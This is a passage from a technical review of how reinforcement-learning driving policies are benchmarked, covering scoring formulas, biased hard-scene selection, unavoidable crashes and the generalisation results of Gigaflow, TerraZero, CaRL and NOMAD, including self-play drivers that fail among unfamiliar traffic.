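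Val14 is still useful for catching bad driving, because a policy that fails in basic scenes cannot be considered robust in rare ones. However, a score in the nineties does not show that a policy is safe. PDM-Closed scored 97.9 for avoiding at-fault collisions, which are those the benchmark's rules blame on the tested car. That is roughly two crashes per 100 scenes, or one in about 12 minutes of driving. Some of these crashes may be artefacts of crude simulated traffic, but that crash rate would be unacceptable for a human driver.

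### What a crash costs in the score

BehaviorBench scores each scene with a product:

score = (1 − C) · (1 − R) · G · (0.2 · comfort + 0.5 · alignment + 0.3 · centring)

C is 1 if the car causes an at-fault collision and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if the car leaves the road, and G is 1 only if it reaches its goal. The three qualities in the last bracket range from 0 to 1. Comfort falls with harsh acceleration and jerk, alignment is the share of time the car points along its lane, and centring falls as the car moves away from the middle of the lane.

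Suppose a car passes the parked truck and scores 0.90 for comfort, 0.95 for alignment and 0.90 for centring. The bracket is then 0.18 + 0.475 + 0.27 = 0.925. If the car hits the pedestrian, C becomes 1, which makes the first factor and the whole score 0, however smoothly the car drove before. The first pedestrian collision only halves the usual CARLA route score, so a policy that completes the route can still score 50 out of 100.

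A car that waits behind the truck until time runs out scores zero, because G is 0, and so does a car that kills somebody. The score therefore gives no credit for failing safely. In Interactive1k scenes with IDM traffic, a PPO policy scored 46.7 and a plain IDM planner 15.1, although the PPO policy caused at-fault collisions in 4.0 per cent of scenes and the IDM planner in 1.7 per cent. The PPO policy scored higher because it reached its goal about five times as often. The score is a reasonable way to rank planners for usefulness, but the collision rate, which BehaviorBench reports separately, is a better first measure of safety.

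Averaging weakens the penalty further. Suppose a policy scores 0.925 in each of 1,000 scenes. If it crashed in one of them instead, its average out of 100 would fall from 92.5 to 92.41. It would lose as much by driving about 6 millimetres further from the centre of the lane in every scene.

### Distance to a recorded path

Many open-loop evaluations score a plan by its L2 error, the average distance in metres between the plan and the path the recorded driver took. This takes little computation and works tolerably well when only one course of action makes sense, but there are often several reasonable ways to respond to a hazard.

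A recorded driver travelling at a steady 10 metres per second might steer round a pedestrian at the edge of the road with 40 centimetres to spare. One policy plans to brake at 3 metres per second squared and stay behind the pedestrian. After one, two and three seconds, it would be 1.5, 6 and 13.5 metres behind the recorded car, so its average distance from the recorded positions, or L2 error, is 7 metres. A second policy copies the recorded path but runs 50 centimetres closer to the pedestrian and hits them. Its L2 error is half a metre, 14 times smaller than that of the safe plan. Researchers often report a separate collision check beside the L2 error, which can detect the collision, but the safe plan still scores badly on distance.

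In Wagner and colleagues' KITScenes score, each scene has three reference paths, and a plan earns points according to the one it most resembles. A plan earns up to 10 points for a path like the expert's, up to 7 for the right manoeuvre at the wrong speed, up to 4 for a reasonable manoeuvre that ignores the instruction, 1 for leaving the road and 0 for a crash. Jerky or winding plans lose up to 2 points for discomfort. A plan that resembles none of the references gets 3.5 points, minus any discomfort penalty.

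Wagner and colleagues checked the score against closed-loop results from Bench2Drive in CARLA. The correlation was 0.59, compared with −0.45 for L2 error (negative because a larger error is worse). This is a modest improvement. Squaring the correlations suggests that the new score accounts for about 35 per cent of the variation in closed-loop results and L2 error for about 20 per cent.

The new score also has a gap that matters for edge cases, because its reference paths can reward or penalize only the alternatives and accidents that an annotator thought of. The crash references show cars running into the vehicle ahead or into fixed objects such as signs and buildings. A plan that would hit a crossing pedestrian but resembles no reference gets the default 3.5. If the expert slowed for the pedestrian and the plan follows the same line somewhat faster, the plan could match the wrong-speed reference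 and earn up to 7.

NAVSIM's evaluator runs each plan for a few seconds against recorded traffic, without using a reference path, and combines sub-scores for at-fault collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort. The second version adds others, including traffic lights and lane keeping. Published scores can depend on how many plans a model gives per scene. Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *NativeDrive*, report 88.8 for their model on the first version of NAVSIM when it gives one plan, and 93.8 when it gives six and the evaluator keeps whichever scores best. A car on the road has no such evaluator to choose for it. Fan and colleagues label the two kinds of result clearly, but other models' results in the same comparison are easy to misread. AutoVLA scores 80.5 after imitation alone and 92.1 after RL, but the second figure also comes from the best of six plans,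 so the difference can't all be attributed to RL. Fan and colleagues' own model gained five points from the extra attempts without any RL.

### Choosing hard scenes by one model's failures

The scores above can be misleading even when the scenes are a fair sample, and many hard test sets are not fair samples. The easiest way to find hard scenes is to run an existing model and keep the ones it fails, but this puts that model at an unfair disadvantage in any later comparison on them.

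A hard subset built from one policy's failures can make an equally good policy look more robust. For example, suppose two policies each fail 50 of 1,000 scenes, and their failures are unrelated. If the subset consists of the 50 scenes that the first policy failed, the first policy fails all of them, while the second fails only two or three. The second policy therefore looks about 20 times more robust, even though it is no better. In practice, failures overlap because some scenes are hard for every policy. But even if the second policy failed half of the subset, it would still appear twice as good as the first.

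*CoIRL-AD* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that combines imitation and RL with LAW, a baseline trained by imitation. Its "long-tail" test uses two groups of nuScenes scenes, one in which LAW had a high L2 error and one in which it had a high collision rate. The combined model did much better than LAW in both groups, but these results alone can't separate the benefit of RL from the effect of choosing LAW's worst scenes. Some of the improvement is probably real, because the combined model also did better when both models were trained in Singapore and tested in Boston, on scenes that weren't chosen for LAW's errors. The long-tail scenes also don't necessarily contain rare events. LAW may have had a high L2 error in some of them only because it planned a different but equally safe path from the recorded driver's.

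Test14-Hard has the same bias, but against PDM-Closed, because its builders chose scenes where PDM-Closed performed worst. A learned planner's win over PDM-Closed on this set therefore shows only that it does better on those scenes. The set can still be useful for comparing two learned planners if both resemble PDM-Closed to a similar degree.

Interactive1k avoids the problem by scoring the recordings themselves. Each recording gets points for other road users' paths that cross the car's (weight 0.30), time spent less than three seconds from a collision (0.20), braking or accelerating near others (0.15), steering near others (0.15), the number of road users within 40 metres (0.10) and the distance to the goal (0.10). Each component has a cap, such as four crossing paths. The total is halved if the car can reach its goal without turning or changing lanes. The 1,000 highest-scoring recordings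 form the test.

The formula scores difficulty without considering any planner's weaknesses, but it favours some kinds of difficulty over others. Suppose a recorded driver going straight along a quiet street braked for one pedestrian who stepped out from behind a truck. One crossing path adds 0.075 to the score, two seconds close to a collision add about 0.07, and moderately hard braking adds perhaps 0.075. Three people or vehicles nearby and 60 metres to the goal together add 0.09. The formula then halves the total of about 0.31 to 0.15 because the car went straight on. A left turn through heavy traffic can score close to 1. Interactive1k is therefore a test of crowded driving, and the formula would tend to leave out a sudden hazard on an empty street, which many people would consider an edge case.

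### Publishing the scenario types before training

Hand-written tests are the best candidates for testing a new kind of event, but only while the events stay out of training. Once the events are public, developers can train a model on all of them. Bench2Drive comes with official training data covering the same 44 types of scenario as its 220 test routes. A model that learns from this data and then passes a test has handled a familiar type of event in a new place or different weather. That result is worthwhile, but it supports only the weak form of the robustness claim.

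3CSim's scenarios could also end up being used for training, since its code is public and Čávojský and colleagues intend it both for testing policies and for producing datasets of corner cases. Falling luggage in sunshine would be a much less novel test for a policy that had trained on falling luggage in fog.

Publishing the scenarios lets other researchers repeat the test and check that the scenarios make sense. If they were all secret, it would be hard to tell a difficult test from a broken one. A sensible compromise is to publish some types of scenario for development and keep others hidden. Even then, a developer may learn from repeated attempts which kinds of failure the hidden test contains.

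### Counting collisions that nobody could avoid

Some simulated crashes tell us nothing about the policy. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres per second, when a hidden pedestrian steps out 12 metres ahead. With half a second to react and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 21 metres to stop. If it has no room to swerve, every policy that enters the scene at that speed will hit the pedestrian. (If the policy controlled the car earlier, it could have approached the truck more slowly, so the test should begin before that choice.)

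Adversarial tests are especially prone to including scenes where no policy could avoid a crash, because an algorithm that looks for crashes will find the unavoidable ones first. Suppose crashes are unavoidable in 30 of 100 scenes, and two policies crash in 40 and 35 scenes overall. In the 70 scenes where driving well could help, the first policy crashed ten times and the second five, so the first had twice as many avoidable crashes, though the totals make the difference look small. Recorded scenes are less prone to this problem because the human driver usually came through them safely, which proves that a safe path existed. ReGentS adds rules to discard unavoidable crashes, and any adversarial benchmark needs something similar.

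At-fault rules are meant to solve the problem in ordinary traffic. Under BehaviorBench's version, which follows nuPlan's, the tested car is at fault if it hits something stationary or a vehicle ahead. It is not at fault if it was standing still or if another vehicle hit it from behind without a lane change. In a side-on collision, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes.

BehaviorBench counts any contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the tested car's fault. That would be a sensible presumption on a real street, but the benchmark's pedestrians and cyclists follow recorded movements and don't react to the car. As written, the rule puts the tested car at fault even if it has stopped and one of them runs into it.

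Crashes that the tested car didn't cause can also lower its score, because BehaviorBench ends a scene at any collision. A car that another vehicle hits from behind never reaches its goal and scores zero. Its at-fault collision rate doesn't change, which is another reason to read that rate separately. But the rate also leaves out crashes in which another driver runs a red light and hits the tested car from the side, even if a careful human would have seen the other vehicle coming and braked.

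## How well do simulator-trained policies drive on new maps and recorded traffic?

Gigaflow, a self-play system that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues developed at Apple, provides some of the best evidence that a policy can drive well in places it never trained in. The researchers trained one policy in a simple simulated world, without recordings of human driving. They then tested it on CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, where it outscored planners that other teams had built for each benchmark.

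### Gigaflow's training world

The researchers made 128 training maps by stretching, skewing and mirroring eight CARLA maps, which had 136 kilometres of road in total. In each simulated world, the simulator placed between one and 150 road users at random and gave each one a destination, often with a few waypoints on the way. Nobody scripted any scenarios. Merges, traffic jams and standoffs at junctions arose because many road users were trying to reach their destinations at once.

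Eight GPUs ran 38,400 of these worlds in parallel and simulated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in under ten days. At the quoted price of less than $5 per million kilometres, the run would cost under $8,000. Training on this scale helps with rare events if the simulator can produce them. The run had about a trillion steps, so a situation that arises once in a billion steps would have come up about a thousand times.

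One network controlled every road user, including cyclists and pedestrians. A simulated pedestrian was in effect a very small vehicle that steered like a car and usually had a strong incentive not to get hit. The simulator also did not model one object hiding another. Each road user received the positions and speeds of up to 20 of the nearest others within 200 metres. The policy was therefore never trained on a hidden pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck.

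### How reward conditioning produces different drivers

If every car runs the same policy, the cars may learn to rely on one another's habits. Gigaflow counters this with reward conditioning. At the start of each episode, the simulator draws a new set of reward weights for each road user. Reaching a waypoint or the destination is always worth 1, but the penalties vary:

collision penalty = α + 0.1 × speed in metres per second, with α between 0 and 3

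red-light penalty = between 0 and 1

Other weights cover leaving the road, harsh acceleration, reversing, driving against the lane's direction and keeping to the centre of the lane. The network takes each road user's own weights as input, and PPO trains it to maximise the resulting reward.

In a collision at 10 metres per second, a driver with α = 3 loses four points and a driver with α = 0 loses one, which equals the reward for a waypoint. The penalty for running a red light also varies between drivers. Gigaflow discounts rewards by 0.1 per cent per 0.3-second step, so waiting ten seconds at a light reduces the value of a single remaining goal by about 0.03. Ignoring the smaller reward terms, running the light at an empty junction increases the total reward only for drivers whose red-light penalty is below about 0.03, so most drivers stop but a few don't.

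Road users can't see one another's weights, so when a car approaches a junction, the policy has to judge from the car's movement whether it will stop, and cope if it doesn't. After training, the researchers can set the weights to careful values to get a cautious driver that has practised among reckless ones. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* found that a very long run of self-play was not enough by itself to produce robust policies, and credits this method with producing them.

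The researchers also added drivers whose behaviour no reward weight would explain. Up to 5 per cent of road users occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked sharply at arbitrary moments. The policy learned from sharing the road with these impaired drivers, but not from the impaired drivers' own experience. Because Gigaflow's training included cars that brake for no reason, a test containing one would not support the strong form of the robustness claim.

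It is less clear how much the reward weights added to the variety of dangerous behavior. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues ran the policy in nuPlan scenes with 200 random settings of the weights and looked for the weights that best explained the differences in its paths. The preferred position within the lane explained the most, and the collision weight was not among the top six. This is partly because ordinary scenes seldom involve a risk of collision, but it also suggests that much of the visible variety was in lane position, route and comfort.

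### Discarding uneventful driving

Gigaflow discards routine driving through a method called advantage filtering. It keeps a step only if:

|A| ≥ 0.01 × M

Here A is the step's estimated advantage, and M is a moving average of each batch's largest absolute advantage. If M is 2, the filter drops any step whose advantage is between −0.02 and 0.02. This removes steps where a car cruises along an empty road, which go almost exactly as well as expected, and keeps near-misses, which go much better or worse than expected.

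The filter removed about 80 per cent of steps and made training 2.3 times faster. In a smaller experiment without the filter, the policy levelled off at a substantially lower score on one of the CARLA tests and failed to reach up to 5 per cent of its goals in time. Filtering is a sensible way to learn more from rare events, but it can only select from events that the simulator has already produced.

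### Scores against the specialists

The table compares Gigaflow with the best earlier specialist that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues list for each test. All scores are out of 100.

| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier specialist | Type of specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, public test routes | 93 | 90 | Hand-written rules |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 | Hand-written rules |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 | Hand-written rules |
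| nuPlan Val14 | 93.8 | 92.2 | Learned model with a search over plans |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 at most | Imitation |

The researchers ran the CARLA specialist themselves to get its scores. Its developers reported 94 on the LAV routes, and its score there varied by about nine points between runs, so Gigaflow's seven-point lead is uncertain. Gigaflow's lead on nuPlan is small but much larger than the variation between its runs. Waymax has no overall score, so the researchers made one by multiplying progress by the share of scenes in which the car neither crashed nor left the road. The collision rates give a clearer comparison, with Gigaflow colliding in 0.43 per cent of Waymax scenes and the imitation policy in 4.59 per cent.

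In these tests, the IDM formula largely determined how the surrounding vehicles reacted, so Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' description of the results as driving among human drivers needs some qualification. In both nuPlan and Waymax, the surrounding vehicles started where real vehicles had been, and the formula then controlled them. The Waymax vehicles did follow the recorded drivers' paths, but at speeds that the formula set.

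The setting was still new to the policy, which had trained in distorted synthetic towns among copies of itself. It now drove on maps of real streets among cars that followed a formula absent from its training. The recorded data also contained wrong or missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appeared at the last moment. A policy that had only memorised its training roads would have failed under these conditions.

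The policy is "zero-shot" only in the sense that it was not trained on benchmark recordings. The researchers retrained it many times while fixing simulator bugs, and they note that each round of fixes also improved the benchmark results. Those results may therefore have had some influence on the design.

### The developers' audit of the crashes

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision on nuPlan and Waymax and decided for themselves which ones the policy could have avoided.

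On nuPlan, the policy had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and the researchers held it responsible for none of them. They attributed nine to faulty starting positions or sensor noise, such as another road user appearing inside the car. In four others, a replayed pedestrian walked into the car while it was standing still or taking evasive action. In the last two, another vehicle ran a red light.

The tested car had 187 collisions in 44,097 Waymax scenes. The researchers attributed about 104 of them to unavoidable behaviour by the simulated traffic, such as another car swerving straight into the tested one, and about 78 to scenes that began with the tested car already touching something, usually a pedestrian. They judged the remaining five at-fault and avoidable, but thought other factors had contributed to those too.

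Most of these explanations are plausible, since no policy can avoid a collision that has already happened when the scene begins. The researchers published videos of all the failures, so others can check their work. But they were judging their own system, and some of their decisions are debatable. The policy scored 98.4 out of 100 on nuPlan's automatic measure of avoiding at-fault collisions, so most or all of the crashes that the researchers excused must have counted as the policy's fault under nuPlan's rule.

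The two traffic-light crashes matter most for edge cases. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say they wanted a defensive driver that could avoid a collision even when another vehicle behaved erratically. Running a red light is erratic behavior, so by that standard both crashes are failures unless the car had no time to respond, even though the other driver broke the law.

### Three million kilometres among copies

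In the researchers' own simulator, the Gigaflow policy reportedly drove an average of more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. Each simulated world had 50 vehicles, all run by copies of the policy.

They also made the traffic calmer than in training. They gave every driver the highest penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. They removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' motion and restored CARLA's ordinary traffic lights. The drivers made 15 decisions a second instead of about three. A 10-centimetre margin on the perceived size of vehicles kept the vehicles further apart.

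The average comes from many separate ten-minute drives. It is an impressive result for a traffic simulator and shows that the policy is extremely reliable when everyone else drives in the same careful way. For reference, the paper notes that US drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. But those drivers share the road with people who are drunk, distracted or lost, and Gigaflow's test included no such drivers.

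The Waymax results suggest how much the policy's safety record depends on the test conditions. The 44,097 scenes last eight seconds each, or 98 hours in total. If the policy caused only the five crashes that its developers blamed on it, it had one avoidable crash about every 20 hours. In self-play it had one incident of any kind every 153,000 hours, a rate nearly 8,000 times lower. Some of the difference comes from the crude behaviour of the Waymax traffic and from starting each scene partway through a traffic situation. Even so, a rate that can change this much with the traffic should not serve as a general measure of safety.

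### How new the CARLA roads were

Gigaflow's training maps came from CARLA, so its CARLA test is less novel than the other two. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) describes an updated version of the Longest6 test whose routes run through CARLA's towns 1 to 6. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues don't name the eight towns they used for training, but CARLA has a limited number of towns, so the policy had very probably trained on distorted versions of at least some of the roads in the test.

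The traffic and hazards were new to the policy, because CARLA uses rule-based vehicles and scripted events that the tested car triggers as it approaches. The CARLA scores are therefore good evidence that the policy can handle unfamiliar traffic, but weak evidence that it can handle unfamiliar roads, which nuPlan and Waymax test better.

Nobody outside Apple can easily check these results, because the simulator is proprietary. A team in Tartu tried to reproduce the approach with open software, but *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* reports that the team's policies did not reach Gigaflow's performance. TerraZero, a similar system, provides some independent support because it reached about the same score on nuPlan.

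### TerraZero and practice on rare events

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) at the software company Applied Intuition trained a policy by self-play. As in Gigaflow, they used reward conditioning and no examples of human driving, but they objected that Gigaflow's maps were synthetic and that its world lacked roadworks, crash sites, cars parked at the kerb and jaywalking pedestrians. TerraZero takes its maps from real driving datasets and adds these hazards with code. It can close a lane with cones, position damaged cars as if after a rear-end collision, or send a pedestrian across the road between junctions.

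The policy scored 94.19 on Val14, slightly above Gigaflow's 93.8. But the test was much less novel for TerraZero, which had trained on nuPlan's maps of the same four cities and with some traffic that used the same car-following formula as the test traffic. Wu and colleagues also adjusted the policy's reward weights for each benchmark, without retraining it. Given these advantages, the 0.4-point lead is no evidence that TerraZero copes better with unfamiliar conditions.

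TerraZero outscored earlier planners on interPlan, a benchmark that adds roadworks, accidents, jaywalkers and difficult overtaking manoeuvres to nuPlan scenes. On the 80 official scenes, it scored 70.87, while the best earlier planner, which uses rules and considers 60 possible plans at each step, scored 63.66. On a larger set of 335 scenes, TerraZero scored 71.31 and the best earlier learned planner 61.82, so the lead does not depend on a handful of scenes.

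Wu and colleagues attribute this success to practice, noting that interPlan's hazards resemble those in TerraZero's training. A jaywalker in interPlan is therefore a new scene for this policy but a familiar kind of event. This is a good argument for putting rare events into the simulator. It also means that the best interPlan score provides little evidence about how the policy would handle hazards that no developer thought to include.

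TerraZero was also less safe in rare scenes than in ordinary ones, even though it had practised the hazards in the rare scenes. For avoiding at-fault collisions, it scored 99.0 on the ordinary scenes of Val14 and 95.5 on the rare scenes of the larger interPlan set, where it lost between four and five times as many points. Wu and colleagues say that progress, not safety, limits the overall score. This is arithmetically true, because the progress component was only 67.1, but the collisions would matter more to a passenger.

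### Policies trained on the benchmark's own material

Jaeger and colleagues' policy, CaRL, learns from a very simple reward. At each step it receives:

reward = percentage of route completed × penalty factors − T

The penalty factors are 1 for good driving and lower for faults such as speeding. T is 1 for a collision or a red-light violation and 0 otherwise. Either one also ends the drive, so a policy that crashes halfway along its route misses the 50 points it could still have earned and has 1 point deducted.

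CaRL was trained in CARLA for 300 million steps and, with small changes, in nuPlan for 500 million. It scored 90.6 on Val14 with reactive traffic, below Gigaflow's 93.8, even though Gigaflow had never trained in nuPlan. This is some evidence for the value of Gigaflow's varied self-play world, but Gigaflow also had about 2,000 times as many training steps, which may explain some of the gap.

CaRL scored 64 on the updated Longest6 routes, far better than two earlier RL planners (22 and 7) but worse than a set of hand-written rules (73). The rules had an unfair advantage because they were given the type and details of each upcoming hazard. Gigaflow scored 92 on the older version, but that score isn't comparable because traffic in the new version moves two to three times faster. CaRL's score left considerable room for improvement even though it had trained in the same simulator.

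Charraut and colleagues used Waymo recordings and their V-Max toolkit to train policies that drive a single vehicle. The best policy completed 97.4 per cent of scenarios from the same dataset and failed about one in 38. This shows at most that RL can handle new scenes of a familiar type.

They also point out that recorded scenes can make driving easier. If a simulator uses the recorded driver's last position as the goal, that goal may lie just before a red light or in the middle of a junction where the driver stopped to give way. A policy can then stop in the right place just by reaching its goal, without responding to the light or other traffic. V-Max reconstructs longer routes to avoid this, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added goals beyond the recorded endpoint in their Waymax test.

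In *DriveZero*, Xiaomi's object-level policy teaches a camera-based student. The object-level policy was trained in worlds built from nuPlan recordings and averaged 93.0 across three nuPlan test sets, each run with both replayed and reactive traffic. An optional search raised the average to 93.6. At each step, it tries several of the policy's likely actions in a short simulation and replaces the default only if another action looks clearly better.

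The report on DriveZero emphasises that the policy beat the recorded human drivers on every test set. This is less impressive than it sounds because, in reactive traffic, the benchmark replays the human's movements while the surrounding cars behave differently from the recording, so the replayed driver can't brake for them. Wu and colleagues list a score of only 82.1 for this replay on Val14, mainly because of collisions that the original drivers didn't have.

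Xiaomi's engineers also compared ordinary training, in which the policy controls one car, with self-play, in which it practises with other learners. Self-play brought only a small benefit on nuPlan. The engineers argue that this is because the benchmark's formula-driven traffic does not reward more natural interaction, and they still chose self-play for their road tests. Their explanation is reasonable, but if it is right, nuPlan scores are not a sensitive measure of how well policies handle other drivers.

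### Moving to another city

In a separate experiment on new maps, Wu and colleagues trained five policies, each on a different source: Waymo's maps, all of nuPlan, nuPlan's US cities, Las Vegas alone, and five CARLA towns. They tested every policy on Waymo scenes and in each of the four nuPlan cities. The safety score ran from 0 to 1 and used the worst of four measures, including collisions and staying on the road.

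The source of the training maps made almost no difference. Average safety scores ranged from 0.722 for the policy trained on the five CARLA towns to 0.740 for the best policy. The test city mattered far more, with an average score of 0.54 in Las Vegas and more than 0.8 in the other nuPlan cities. The policy trained only on Las Vegas had no advantage there. Each combination covered only about 100 scenes with replayed traffic, so the evaluation could easily have missed small differences. Still, five synthetic towns with enough variation seem to prepare a policy for real road layouts about as well as hundreds of thousands of real map scenes.

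The policies also drove well in Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left. The one trained only on US cities scored 0.747 there for realism, against 0.748 for one whose training included Singapore. Wu and colleagues conclude that the policy follows the local lanes and has not memorised a side of the road. This is real generalisation, but the map helped a great deal, because it gives the direction of every lane. (For Gigaflow, left-hand traffic wasn't new at all, since a mirrored map of a right-hand town is a map of a left-hand one.)

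An imitation policy did much worse on a similar move. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on recorded driving in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where it reached its goal in 42 per cent of scenes. Their method, NOMAD, then adapted the policy without recordings of people driving in Singapore. It placed cars and goals on segments of the city's map, using known speed limits and traffic density, and trained the policy by having copies of it drive there. Each car received a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. To preserve some of the human driving style, a further penalty discouraged the policy from dropping actions that were likely under the Boston policy.

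Success in Singapore rose to over 90 per cent, and the policy's driving also became more like that of local drivers. NOMAD is a practical way to prepare for a new city, but the adapted policy had practised on Singapore's map before the test, so its result is evidence about new scenes in a familiar city. The original policy, which had no RL training, was tested in a new setting and succeeded 42 per cent of the time.

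### What each test adds

The table sets out what was new to the policy in each test.

| Policy and test | Relevant training | New in the test | Degree of "unseen" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow on nuPlan and Waymax | Distorted CARLA maps, copies of itself | Real street maps, formula-driven traffic, data errors | New setting |
| Gigaflow on CARLA | The same | Rule-based traffic and scripted hazards, on roads it probably knew | New setting, perhaps some new kinds of event |
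| Gigaflow over 3 million km | The same | Starting positions and routes | New scene |
| TerraZero on Val14 | Maps of the same cities, partly similar traffic | Recorded starting positions | New scene |
| TerraZero on interPlan | Generated roadworks, crashes and jaywalkers | Arrangement of the hazards | New scene |
| TerraZero between datasets | Maps from one source | Other cities, sometimes the other side of the road | New setting |
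| CaRL on CARLA and nuPlan | The same simulators | Routes and recorded scenes | New scene |
| V-Max on Waymo recordings | Recordings from the same dataset | Individual recordings | New scene at most |
| Xiaomi's policy on nuPlan | Worlds built from nuPlan recordings | Individual recordings | New scene |
| NOMAD in Singapore | Singapore's map | Recorded scenes in that city | New scene |

The evidence for new scenes is strong, because several teams obtained high scores with different simulators and rewards. The evidence for new maps is nearly as strong, because Gigaflow and TerraZero both moved from synthetic towns to real streets without a large loss in performance, at least when the policy receives an accurate map and the positions of other road users.

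There is little evidence on new kinds of event. Gigaflow's policy got through some situations that nobody had scripted, such as a blocked highway where several lanes had to merge into one. Late in training, every car succeeded in all 100 trials. But the policy had already practised merging and driving around stationary vehicles, so only the combination was new. All the other drivers were also copies of the policy.

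CARLA's scripted pedestrians come closest to a new kind of event because they dart from the pavement into the road without reacting to the car. The pedestrians in Gigaflow's training were trying to reach a destination, usually without getting hit. Darting pedestrians and cyclists accounted for 20 per cent of Gigaflow's infractions in CARLA. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues class these infractions as a limitation of the benchmark and argue that a policy could avoid them only by drastically overfitting to that scenario.

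They may be right about some of these collisions, particularly where the pedestrian left too little room to stop. But on the Longest6 routes, the rule-based specialist had a pedestrian collision rate of 0.00, against 0.02 for Gigaflow. The specialist's developers wrote it for CARLA, so it may have had the kind of scenario-specific tuning that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues object to. Its lower collision rate still suggests that a car could avoid at least some of these pedestrians.

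TerraZero's simulator would allow a more direct test, because researchers can switch each of its hazard generators on or off independently. They could train one policy with every hazard and another with every hazard except jaywalkers, then compare the two on interPlan's jaywalking scenes. If the second policy braked nearly as reliably as the first, that would support the strong form of the claim.

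## What happens when other drivers behave differently from those in training?

Gigaflow's policy crashed far more often in Waymax than among copies of itself, but the two tests differed in too many ways to tell how much of the increase came from the other drivers. Later experiments kept the policy and the scenes the same and changed only the traffic.

### How copies settle on a convention

Self-play became well known through games such as chess and Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that in such games a reward for winning is enough to produce strong play against any opponent. Driving is different because road users have their own destinations but also have to coordinate, and there is often more than one workable way to do it.

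Suppose a parked van blocks car A's lane, leaving a gap wide enough for one car. Car B is coming the other way in a clear lane. Many human drivers follow the convention that the car with the blocked lane waits. The car that passes first gets a reward of 1, and the car that passes second gets 0.9 because of the delay. If both cars wait until time runs out, they each get 0. If both go, they crash and each get −1. The first number in each cell is A's reward.

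| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −1, −1 | 1, 0.9 |
| A waits | 0.9, 1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by waiting if B goes, and by going if B waits. This creates two stable equilibria, in which neither driver can gain by being the only one to change behaviour. The car with the blocked lane waits in one, as humans expect, and goes first in the other. Both equilibria give the two cars 1.9 points in total, so a reward for arriving safely doesn't favour the one humans expect.

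Chance differences early in training can determine which of the two conventions the cars learn. If the other car goes with probability q, going is worth 1 − 2q on average and waiting is worth 0.9q, so waiting is better once q is above about 34 per cent. Suppose untrained cars happen to go 40 per cent of the time when their lane is blocked and 30 per cent when it is clear. Cars in the clear lane then do better by waiting, and cars in the blocked lane do better by going. PPO makes both choices more probable, which strengthens the incentive for each, and the copies soon settle on the opposite of the human convention.

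The policy goes when its lane is blocked and waits when its lane is clear. This works perfectly when a copy of the policy drives the other car, with an average reward of 0.95 per car. When a human drives the other car, the policy's average reward falls to −0.5. If the policy's lane is blocked, both cars go and crash, and if its lane is clear, both wait and neither gets through. A careful driver would notice that the other car wasn't slowing down and would stop in time, but training only with copies gives a policy little incentive to learn this.

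The example is invented, but Cornelisse and colleagues cite earlier research that found the same problem in the cooperative card game Hanabi, the negotiation game Diplomacy and simplified traffic games. Self-play programs developed private conventions that often failed with human partners. Cornelisse and colleagues add that a driving policy rewarded only for arriving safely could learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road.

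### The same scenes with different traffic

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, published in May 2026, measures how much unfamiliar driver behavior matters in simulated driving. Its main RL planner trained through self-play with PPO for 100 billion steps, with a simple reward for reaching the goal without crashing or leaving the road. The researchers then tested it in the 1,000 crowded scenes of Interactive1k with eight kinds of traffic.

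In one kind of traffic, the other cars were copies of the planner. Three more kinds used a single reward-conditioned policy set to drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, and a fifth mixed these three styles. The remaining kinds were IDM cars, log replay, and SMART, a model trained to imitate recorded Waymo traffic. The table gives the PPO planner's results.

| Traffic | Score out of 100 | At-fault collisions | Goals reached |
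|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of the PPO planner | 59.5 | 0.5% | 96.9% |
| Aggressive | 58.4 | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Normal | 54.1 | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| Mixture of three styles | 51.5 | 3.1% | 86.8% |
| SMART | 48.5 | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| IDM | 46.7 | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| Cautious | 44.3 | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Log replay | 38.8 | 21.2% | 63.7% |

The planner caused over six times as many collisions among cautious drivers as among aggressive ones, so aggressive driving doesn't explain the danger. The likelier explanation is that the aggressive drivers resemble the planner. Both give no weight to comfort and little to collisions (0.2 for the aggressive drivers and 0.5 for the planner, compared with 3 for the normal and cautious drivers). The planner seems to have learned to drive among cars like itself, which left it poorly prepared for hesitant ones.

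IDM traffic is somewhat harder to drive in, perhaps because IDM cars respond only to the vehicle ahead of them. The at-fault collision rate of PDM-Closed, the rule-based planner, rose from 0.9 per cent among PPO cars to 1.7 per cent among IDM cars. But the PPO planner's rate rose eightfold with the same change in traffic, so most of that increase must come from its training.

More training didn't help. The researchers tested versions of the planner saved throughout the 100 billion training steps. Its collision rate stayed near zero against copies of itself but about ten times higher against IDM traffic, with no steady improvement. When they repeated the run with a reward that also covered comfort and lane keeping, the gap was even larger. This is strong evidence that training longer with the same kind of drivers doesn't prepare a policy for different ones.

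### Limits of the comparison

The log-replay figure of 21.2 per cent may overstate the danger, because replayed cars can't brake or swerve to avoid a collision. If a policy reaches a junction two seconds earlier than the recorded driver did, a replayed car may drive straight at it where a human driver would have stopped.

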